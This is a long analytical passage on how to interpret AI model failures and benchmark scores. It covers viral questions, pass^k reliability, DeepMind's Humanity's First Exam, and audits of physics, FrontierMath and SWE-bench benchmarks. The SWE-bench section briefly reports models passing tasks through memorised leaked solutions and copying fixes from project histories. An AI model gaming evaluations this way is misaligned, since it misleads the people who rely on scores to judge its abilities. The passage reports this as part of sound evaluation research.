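In February 2026, another question of this kind spread online. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In a test of 53 models, each given the question once, 42 answered "walk". One answer reveals little about any single model, since a model that is right half the time could give either answer, but 42 wrong answers out of 53 are too many for the mistake to be rare.

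*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to salience bias. The question states the distance but not the need for the car, and models respond to what is stated. One sample answer called the question "trickier than it sounds" but still recommended walking, except for people with mobility problems.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly the distance to a car wash affects whether a model says to walk or drive there. Six of the seven models said to walk when the car wash was 100 metres away. Each model's decision score was the logarithm of its odds of choosing walking over driving, so a positive score favours walking. The researchers varied the distance both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car.

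A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would choose to drive at any distance. Its score would therefore stay flat as the distance changed. None of the seven models behaved like this. Their scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as their scores for the coffee shop, but were lower by a roughly constant amount:

car-wash score at distance d ≈ coffee-shop score at distance d − c

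The value of c, the drop in a model's score for walking when the destination is a car wash instead of a coffee shop, ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. Suppose a model's coffee-shop score at 100 metres is 5, which means odds of about 150 to 1 for walking. If c is 2, its car-wash score is 3, and the odds still favour walking by about 20 to 1. If c is 10, its car-wash score is −5, and its answer is to drive. The need for the car influences these models, but in most of them the effect is too weak to outweigh a short distance. The six that failed switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

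The seventh model recommended driving when the distance was 100 metres, but its scores followed the same pattern, so its correct answer is poor evidence that it had recognized that the car was required. A test using only the original question would not have revealed this.

The prompt also makes a large difference. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 100-metre question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no other instructions, the model never said to drive. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30%. Telling the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%. Jo attributes this to the model stating the goal first, which brought out the need for the car. Combining all the instructions gave 100%, although with 20 trials per condition the difference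 between 85% and 100% could be due to chance.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. With the same instruction on its own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials. The researchers also placed the instruction inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, where the surrounding text had nothing to do with cars. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one of these prompts and six of 20 with the other.

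### How Google DeepMind chose its questions

One viral question covers too little to measure how reliable a model is. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark made up entirely of simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

They began with widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models. They added examples from public lists of failures and school-level exams, and sorted a trial set of 500 prompts into 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new questions for each skill and kept those that met these conditions:

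- The question tests one skill, so that a failure is easy to diagnose.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.
- The task is easy to explain, and people can solve it without special knowledge.
- A leading model's failure would look absurd, a criterion that the paper calls "Shock Value".

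The final benchmark uses 136 of the 321 remaining questions, each in a family with three variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. It also reports that at least three of four human raters had answered each original question correctly.

The resulting 544 prompts cover 20 skills. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

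### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on one attempt (pass@1) or on at least one of several (pass@k). Humanity's First Exam focuses on pass^k, which requires every attempt to be right. If a model has the same probability p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for four attempts

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)^4

pass^4 = p^4

A model that succeeds on 97% of attempts has a pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) above 99.99%, but a pass^4 (success on all four) of 0.97^4, or about 89%. Like METR's 80% time horizon, pass^4 sets a higher standard of reliability than a 50% chance of success.

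The exam applies both measures to families. A model passes a family under family pass^4 only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Family pass@4 is more lenient. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean at least one correct answer on each prompt or at least one in the whole family. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would score above 99.99% under either reading.

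The researchers sampled each prompt six times, with no web search or code, so they had more attempts than the measure needs. Yao and colleagues, whose 2024 work on pass^k the exam builds on, handle extra attempts by calculating the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no mistake. If c of n attempts are right, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose a model answers the neon sign question correctly in five of six attempts. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and five of them leave out the mistake, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Its pass@4 is still 100%, because any four attempts include at least three correct answers. This averaging would also explain why the scores do not correspond to whole numbers of families. The best score, 92.4%, would be 125.7 of 136 families.

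### Scores of the leading models

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and scored 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points, and the weakest model scored 18.6% on family pass^4.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on one attempt and 92.4% on the stricter measure, family pass^4, according to Faisal. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Fable 5.2 did not place in the top five, although earlier in November it had set the record on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

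The strict scores also reflect how the errors are distributed. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right 0.97^16 of the time, or about 61%. If it instead always solved 97% of the families and always failed the rest, it would score 97%. The next table gives the calculation for independent errors at other accuracy levels.

| Accuracy on one answer | Four right out of four | 16 right out of 16 |
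|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

If Astra's errors were independent, its 97.8% would give about 70% on the strict measure. Its actual score of 92.4% means its errors were concentrated in a few families. If they all fell in the 7.6% of families it did not pass, it got roughly 29% of the answers in those families wrong.

An error rate of about 2% on every simple task would be hard for users to guard against. A much higher rate on a small group of tasks is easier to manage, provided that users can identify those tasks in advance. Voting over several answers, as in MAKER, might also help, except on prompts where the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

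### Most of the errors are visual

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. These included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (another 23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

Part of this concentration comes from the test itself, because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. But if errors were spread evenly over the prompts, at most 58% of the errors could be visual. The reported share implies that models failed at least about twice as often on prompts with images as on text-only prompts.

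Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols, probably because the model reasons from what it has already taken from the image. If it has misread the colour of a letter in the neon sign, more reasoning will not correct the mistake unless the model examines the image again.

ClockBench, an older visual test released in September 2025, shows a similar weakness. It asks models to read analogue clocks. People scored 89.1% and the best model scored 13.3%. By spring 2026, the best score reported in Stanford University's annual AI Index had reached 50.1%, still far below the human score. Leading models have changed several times since then, so current ones may score higher.

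Humanity's First Exam provides much less evidence about failures like the car-wash mistake. Only four of its 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning, the category where that question would fit best. A model could fail all four and still score 97% on the strict measure.

### What selection does to the scores

Choosing questions because models have failed them is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to everyday use. Astra did not pass 7.6% of families in a set chosen to produce errors. Researchers would need a random sample of the simple questions people ask to estimate how often people meet such errors.

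Viral posts have the same problem to a greater degree, because people share absurd answers much more often than ordinary correct ones. If a model answered a billion questions a day and made one absurd mistake in every 100,000, it would still produce 10,000 absurd answers daily. That would supply social media with plenty of examples, even though most users would rarely get one themselves.

DeepMind's filter was looser than it may sound, however. A question qualified if five models made a single mistake between them in 20 attempts. Even if all five were right 97% of the time on every question, with independent errors, about 46% of questions would qualify:

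1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46

Some questions in the exam may therefore reflect an unlucky attempt by one model, and others a weakness that many models share. Passing the filter does not show which kind a question is.

The filter used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and this choice could also affect the ranking. If new models tend to share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, the filter would have selected more questions that are difficult for Gemini and Claude than for GPT. This may explain part of the lead of the two OpenAI models that scored highest on single attempts. Using the same number of models from each company would remove this doubt.

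Faisal reports that the human raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the top five models. The models did better on one attempt even though the selection should have favoured people, because it removed questions that more than one of the four raters missed and kept questions that some model had missed.

How people would do on the strict measure is less clear. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. People would probably do better than that, because a person who understands a question usually answers it correctly again, but they might also get careless with repeated questions. Until someone tests people in the same way, the strict scores show that models are not perfectly reliable, but not whether they are less reliable than people.

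### After a question becomes famous

Once a failure has gone viral, a correct answer from a later model is hard to interpret. The developer may have added the question to the training data, or the model may have learned from the many posts that explain the answer. Neither would necessarily help the model answer other questions with the same structure.

New variants can separate a general improvement from a patch of this kind, especially if some of them reverse the answer:

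- Someone needs new tyres fitted, and the garage is 50 metres away. The subject has changed, but they should still drive.
- Someone has left their car at the car wash 50 metres away and wants to collect it. The subject is the same, but now they should walk.
- Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the question asks how many sisters one of her sisters has. The answer is six, because the sister does not count herself but does count Alice.

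A model that has learned only to answer "drive" whenever it sees a car wash would fail the second question, and one that has learned only to add one to Alice's sisters would fail the third. Another check would be to vary the distance, as *The Model Says Walk* does. If a model has learned that the car must be there, its preference for driving should no longer depend on how far away the garage is.

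Humanity's First Exam has some protection against patching because its questions are new instead of reused viral ones, and 432 of its 544 prompts are private. Researchers could compare each model's scores on the private prompts and the 112 public ones. If a later model improved much more on the public prompts, that would suggest training on the published questions. Training on large numbers of similar questions, as with TinyGSM, could still raise both scores.

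Google also plans to keep adding questions. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced a public competition on Kaggle, Google's site for data-science contests. Rojas reports that it runs until 15 December and offers $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. New questions will make patching harder, but screening each edition against the latest models would hide progress, as with First Proof. To measure progress, the organisers would need to run every new model on a fixed set of private questions.

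## Telling a model's failure from a fault in the test

Some failures in earlier studies came from faults in the tests. The largest River Crossing puzzles in Apple's original study had no solution, and a careful reader could take some of the statements added to word problems as relevant. Researchers who audited other benchmarks in 2026 found the same kinds of fault on a much larger scale.

### Competence and performance

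In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how someone uses it on a particular occasion. Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020. *Just aware enough* (2026) recounts his argument that a fair comparison with people has to allow for the constraints under which a machine performs.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the distinction between ability and performance with one student who knows the material but fails the exam out of anxiety and another who passes by cheating. Psychologists guard against both kinds of misleading result, but researchers who study language models have mostly used the distinction to question successes.

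A model can also fail because of the test's format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test of whether models can follow what a character wrongly believes. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still assign a higher probability to the right completion.

Harding and Sharadin (2024) proposed a definition that accounts for both misleading failures and misleading successes. A model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and its success is not a coincidence such as having memorized the answer. Applying this definition requires deciding which conditions are appropriate. The worked examples that helped GPT-4 add in base 9 may have brought out an existing ability or taught the model the method on the spot.

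Faulty questions also matter more as models improve. Suppose a share f of the questions is faulty, the grader marks a model wrong on all of them, and the model solves a share a of the sound ones. The share of its errors that come from the test is then

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − a))

If 2% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, they cause 4% of the errors made by a model that solves half of the sound questions, and 67% of the errors made by a model that solves 99% of them. Cobbe and colleagues estimated an upper limit of about 2% for GSM8K.

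### Re-grading six physics benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks whose questions have definite final answers. Most of the team works at Yale, and two core members work at Jump Trading, a trading firm that gave money to the project. Neither institution developed the models in the study.

For four of the benchmarks, the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and collected the 250 questions on which the original graders had rejected every answer. The model had up to five attempts per question on two of these benchmarks and one attempt on the others. Physics PhD students then gave each question one of three labels:

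- Benchmark error (143 questions): the question or its reference answer is faulty. One question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no distance or timing. Another had a reference answer of −√2 because its writer slipped in the last line of arithmetic, and the right answer was 2 − √2.
- Grader error (95 questions): the model was right, but the grader rejected its answer. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity.
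- Model error (12 questions): the question and reference answer are sound, and the model was wrong.

For the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had solved them. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of the 56 they reviewed in CritPt. They fixed nearly all of these, usually by correcting the reference answer or stating a missing assumption.

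The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average score before and after the audit. The last column gives the average number of questions the model got right per attempt, calculated by multiplying each score by the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score (%) | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 27 → 79 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 13 → 70 |
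| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 83 → 76 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 96 → 91 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 31 → 43 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 23 → 47 |

The scores rose for different reasons. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, better grading gave the model credit for dozens of answers the old grading programs had rejected. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the number of right answers fell slightly, so the whole rise came from removing 86 questions. The auditors looked for faults only among questions the model failed, so any faulty question it passed stayed in, which biases the new score upwards. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved the removed questions correctly and the reference answer was wrong.

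CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison, because specialists checked every question, kept 49 of the 50 and used the same grader before and after. On CritPt, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions before any repairs. If it had failed all 14 unreviewed questions, it would still have scored 66% overall, about twice the 32.3% that the company Artificial Analysis reported. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to grading, but they had no access to the official answers and graded against solutions that their own specialists derived.

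The labels involve judgement. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56, which a third student settled. In 22 of the 56, one of the first two students had attributed the rejection to a model error. Counting all 22 as model errors would raise the number of such errors from 12 to at most 34, or 14% of the 250 rejected answers.

The researchers also looked at 45 questions in the corrected sets that GPT-5.6 Sol usually missed. In one, it found the right three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In another, it used a wavelength that the question excluded. In a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, it applied a centre-of-mass argument that requires an extra assumption when the fragments land at different times. This last mistake resembles those in MATH-Perturb, where models used a familiar method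 without checking that it applied.

### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians. Many would take a researcher hours or days to solve. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. A later review using both AI and human checks found errors in 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

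Model rankings stayed similar, but Bogaart and colleagues reported that scores rose for all models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports from secondary sources that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on the hardest tier. Corrections alone can barely explain this rise, so chance or different test settings probably contributed as well. At 35%, the model had solved about 18 of the 50 problems in that tier. Epoch corrected 12 of them and removed seven. Even if the model newly solved all 12 corrected problems and had failed all seven removed ones, it would have solved 30 of the remaining 43, or 70%.

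Epoch's admission of a high error rate is more credible because Epoch was auditing its own product and the result was embarrassing. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and can see all of them except a holdout set. OpenAI therefore had an interest in higher scores, but the corrections also raised its competitors' scores, and an Anthropic model led the new ranking.

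### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks, after engineers had screened out faulty ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the company concluded that 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had serious faults. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a working fix fails if it gives the function another name.

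Faulty tests had lowered models' scores on some tasks, but the same audit also found right answers that probably came from memory of leaked solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it.

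OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented as resistant to contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice after two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%, so models must have passed many of them. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

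OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated test can make rivals' models look better than they are. But OpenAI had made SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both audits also exposed its own mistakes. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outside audit of all of SWE-bench Pro, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Excluding tasks whose main fault was a lenient test, OpenAI's two estimates are about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

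### What people score on the same questions

A model's mistake is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability if people who have the ability make the same mistake. Few perturbation studies have checked whether people do, though GSM1k and Humanity's First Exam are among the exceptions.

Even when a human score exists, people and models may have been tested under different conditions. Lampinen (2024) raised this problem for tests of nested sentences, such as "the keys that the man by the doors holds are old", in which a reader must match each verb to a distant noun. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises it, people may receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get no examples. People's higher scores could partly reflect the practice. Putting the same instructions and practice items in the model's prompt would make the comparison fairer.

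The imbalance can favour people in other ways. In a FrontierMath competition where teams of people attempted some of the problems, the average team scored 19% and the teams collectively solved 35%, according to Digital Applied. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it is like giving a model several attempts, but the model in the comparison had only one. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* therefore puts human performance between the two figures, at around 20% to 30%.

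Human scores also depend on who takes the test. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on the ARC visual puzzles, warns that its averages come from internet workers paid at a particular rate. Different pay, stricter time limits or a broader sample might have changed them. Whether anyone can solve a puzzle is a more stable measure than the average, and it is the one that shows whether the puzzle is sound.

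### A checklist for reported failures

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, proposed a checklist for studies of vision. For the failures of language models, six checks cover most of the faults that researchers have found:

- Solvable: a correct answer exists, and someone other than the author has reached it.
- Unambiguous: competent readers agree on what the question asks, and the grader accepts every equivalent answer.
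- Enough output room: a full solution fits well within the token limit.
- Refusals separated: the researchers report refusals apart from wrong answers.
- Human score known: people have answered the same questions under similar conditions.
- Enough items: the sample is large enough to distinguish the reported drop from chance.

The next table applies these checks to the main studies. It lists only the clearest strengths and doubts.

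| Study | Passes | In doubt | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1k | Solvable, unambiguous, enough items | First version cut off some long answers | 14 people, timed |
| GSM-Symbolic | Solvable | Only 100 original questions | None |
| GSM-NoOp | Enough items for such large drops | Some statements may be ambiguous | None |
| MATH-Perturb | Solvable, enough items for large drops | Only 20 errors per model checked for memorization | None reported |
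| Reversal curse, invented people | Solvable, unambiguous | 30 people per group, though scores were near zero | None |
| Scrambled AIME exams | Solvable | Token limit; refusals counted as errors | None reported |
| Apple's puzzles | Enough attempts at each size | Impossible crossings; 15-disk answers too long | None |
| Humanity's First Exam | Solvable, enough items overall | Only four families on common sense | 90.8% on one attempt |

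A fault in a test explains only the failures it could have caused. The token limit cannot explain why models failed at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and Claude's refusals cannot explain the low scores of open-weight models on scrambled exams.

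## Whether a failure can refute a rising trend

A failure that passes these checks is real, but people can still disagree about what it refutes. Someone who says that AI models are improving may be making any of four claims:

- Success on every task: a model solves every problem of some kind, such as grade-school arithmetic.
- Valid scores: a benchmark score measures the ability the benchmark is named for.
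- Rising averages: newer models score higher on average than older ones.
- Carry-over: the rise in scores will bring a similar rise in what models can do in real work.

One sound counterexample refutes only the claim that a model succeeds on every task. For example, if a model adds 27 and 35 in base 9 and answers 62 instead of 63, it does not always add correctly in base 9.

A single mistake is very weak evidence against the validity of a benchmark score, since a score of 95% already implies that the model misses one question in 20. To refute the score's validity, a critic has to show that something other than the tested ability, such as leaked answers, produced much of the score, or that high-scoring models regularly fail other good tests of the same ability.

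The claim of rising averages would be false if newer models did no better than older ones on the same questions, or if the rise disappeared once researchers corrected faulty questions and grading. A few examples cannot establish this, because

change in score = (questions newly solved − questions newly failed) / all questions

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. A newer model solves 200 that an older one missed, and misses 50 that the older one solved. The newer model's score is 15 percentage points higher, yet a critic could publish 50 examples where it does worse than the older one.

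The claim that benchmark gains will carry over to real work is a forecast, so the evidence against it has to come from that work. It would be wrong if scores kept rising while models completed no more of the tasks that companies or scientists gave them.

### Inflated scores and real progress

To show that inflation explains a rise in scores, a critic needs results for at least two models on two sets of questions. Let S be a model's score on the original benchmark, P its score on fresh or changed questions, and g the gap between them, S − P. From an older model to a newer one,

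growth of P = growth of S − growth of g

The next table applies this to an invented case, with scores in percent.

| | Older model | Newer model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, S | 60 | 95 | +35 |
| Changed questions, P | 45 | 90 | +45 |
| Gap, g | 15 | 5 | −10 |

The original benchmark overstated both models' ability, but the newer model gained more on the changed questions than on the original ones. Inflation can explain most of a rise only if the gap between the two scores grows almost as fast as the original score. If P, the score on the changed questions, had risen only from 45% to 50%, the gap would have grown from 15 points to 45, and inflation would account for 30 of the 35 points gained on the original benchmark.

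A study that reports one model's drop measures g at a single date, so it cannot show whether g is growing. The calculation also assumes that any extra difficulty in the changed questions lowers both models' scores by about the same number of points.

### Ceilings

That assumption fails when scores are near 100%. A model that scores 95% on the original questions can gain only five points there, so further progress on the changed questions will tend to narrow the gap even if the underlying weakness remains.

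One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of a correct answer, which have no upper limit. In the invented case, the odds rise from 1.5 to 19 on the original questions, a factor of about 12.7, and from 0.82 to 9 on the changed ones, a factor of about 11. The newer model therefore improved slightly more on the original questions when measured in odds, although it improved more on the changed ones when measured in points.

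Ability has no natural unit that would settle which measure is right. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, argues that a small gain in benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The benchmark's design also matters. On a benchmark with a steep slope in Epoch AI's index, a small gain in capability takes a model most of the way to the maximum score. But in the invented case, both measures show a large improvement on the changed questions, so the trend is real on either one.

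### Successive models on the same changed questions

Several studies contain this comparison, although their authors usually emphasised the drops. On Huang and colleagues' competition problems, o1-mini, which OpenAI released about four months after GPT-4o, scored 27.3 points higher than GPT-4o on the originals and 39.1 points higher on the hard edits. The gap between the originals and the hard edits therefore shrank by 11.8 points. The odds of a correct answer rose about eightfold on the originals and 5.6-fold on the hard edits, but with 279 problems that difference could be due to chance.

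GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant statement to each question, shows progress that isn't visible in scores on the ordinary questions. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, scores on the ordinary questions fell by 2.2 points, but were close to the ceiling. Scores on the questions with the added statement rose by 14.3 points. Some of this gain could come from guessing better what an ambiguous question meant.

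Scores rose equally on GSM8K and GSM1k from the largest GPT-2 to GPT-4o. This is weak evidence about whether GSM8K scores were inflated in the years between, because the two scores can't differ much when both are near zero or near 100%.

There is little evidence on recent models. Utsho and colleagues ran older and newer models on the same puzzles and found that accuracy still collapsed in the newer ones. No one appears to have published results for the frontier models of 2024, 2025 and 2026 on one fixed set of edited questions. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), recommends benchmarks that keep historically difficult cases, add new ones and test each new generation of models. Such benchmarks would supply the missing values of P.

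### What benchmark designers show about validity

Even if P rises as fast as S, both could measure something narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. The review looked at how each article defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

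Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27.0%, the designers chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain. The reviewers illustrate the risk of this with AIME, whose problems use numbers that suit an exam without calculators, so a high score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

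The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and missing evidence of validity does not make a benchmark invalid. But missing evidence does shift the burden of proof to designers, who should show that a test measures reasoning if they say it does.

Bean and colleagues also used GSM8K as an example. They judged it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but thought it less clear what a score implies about logical reasoning in general. They also thought contamination had probably contributed to the rise in scores. The GSM1k results support this for some model families but not for the frontier models of 2024, whose scores hardly dropped.

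In 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* addressed how to measure validity, which requires separating benchmark results from the capabilities behind them.

### The argument from mechanism

The strongest sceptical argument is that, although average scores have risen, failures show that models produce their answers by a method that will not work on cases unlike the training data.

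In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a classic argument of this kind about the neural networks of their time. They observed that human abilities come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A system that combines words by rules is automatically systematic, because the same words and rules produce both sentences. A neural network could learn both sentences, but it could equally well learn one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks do not explain human systematicity unless they merely implement a system of rules.

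Marcus similarly argues that developers of current AI can fix any known failure by adding training examples, without fixing the general weakness. If he is right, scores will rise as training covers more cases, but performance on other cases will not improve.

The reversal curse seems to fit this picture, since GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given her name. But even small models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. A model can therefore be systematic about facts in its prompt but not about facts it learned in training, so it is hard to say that the model as a whole lacks systematicity.

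Song and colleagues give the argument broader support. They sort failures into three types, which are fundamental failures that stem from a model's design or training and affect many tasks, limitations in particular fields, and inconsistent answers when a question changes slightly. The causes they list for fundamental failures include attention that spreads too thinly over complex tasks, and training on next-token prediction, which favours common patterns over deliberate reasoning. They attribute counting failures partly to how models split text into tokens.

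In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus, who disclosed that Goodman had worked at his first startup, presented the survey as evidence that language models are the wrong approach. The survey does not draw that conclusion. It treats failures as a guide to improving models and leaves open whether models reason as people do. It collects failures without estimating how common they are, so it cannot show whether they are becoming rarer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some types of failure and that the causes of several remain unclear.

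They also describe progress on tests of whether a model can work out what someone else believes. GPT-3 mostly failed these tests, while GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard ones, though small changes to the questions still cause errors. These models all belong to the same broad family of designs, so where a later one succeeds, the design alone cannot have caused the earlier failure.

### One failure, several mechanisms

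Inferring a mechanism from a failure is difficult because different mechanisms can produce the same answer. Marcus himself makes this point about successes. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander announced that AI had mastered compositionality in images, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that a few correct pictures cannot establish this. He cited the psychologist John R. Anderson's argument that many mechanisms can generate the same response.

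The objection applies equally to failures. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. It had drawn all five of the simpler scenes in Alexander's test. One explanation is that GPT-4o had learned particular kinds of scene but could not combine parts in general.

Another explanation is that the model combined parts but occasionally made mistakes. If it got each detail right 90% of the time, independently, it would get a picture with four details entirely right 66% of the time and one with ten details 35% of the time. It would then fail the ten-detail request four times in a row in about 18% of cases, so four failures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

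A series of controlled variations can provide stronger evidence than a single failure. *The Model Says Walk*, for example, varied the distance to a car wash. Researchers could test compositionality in the same way by keeping the number of details fixed and varying how unusual the combination is. If accuracy fell sharply for rare combinations of familiar parts, occasional mistakes would not adequately explain the drop.

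Alexander also questions whether pattern matching and understanding are different in kind. In his view, models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call the deepest ones understanding. That answers the claim that pattern matching can never be enough, but it does not show that current training will reach patterns deep enough for every task.

### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

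Models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others, which might not happen if they learned each benchmark separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings of the models and 0 means unrelated rankings. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, but the page's analysis section appears to reverse the two figures.

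The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that one ability lies behind many scores. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. Models ranging from GPT-2 to one from 2025 will also rank in nearly the same order on almost any test, because everything about the models improved in those years. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test.

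Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same question with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This first component captured about half of the variation. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these were Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title.

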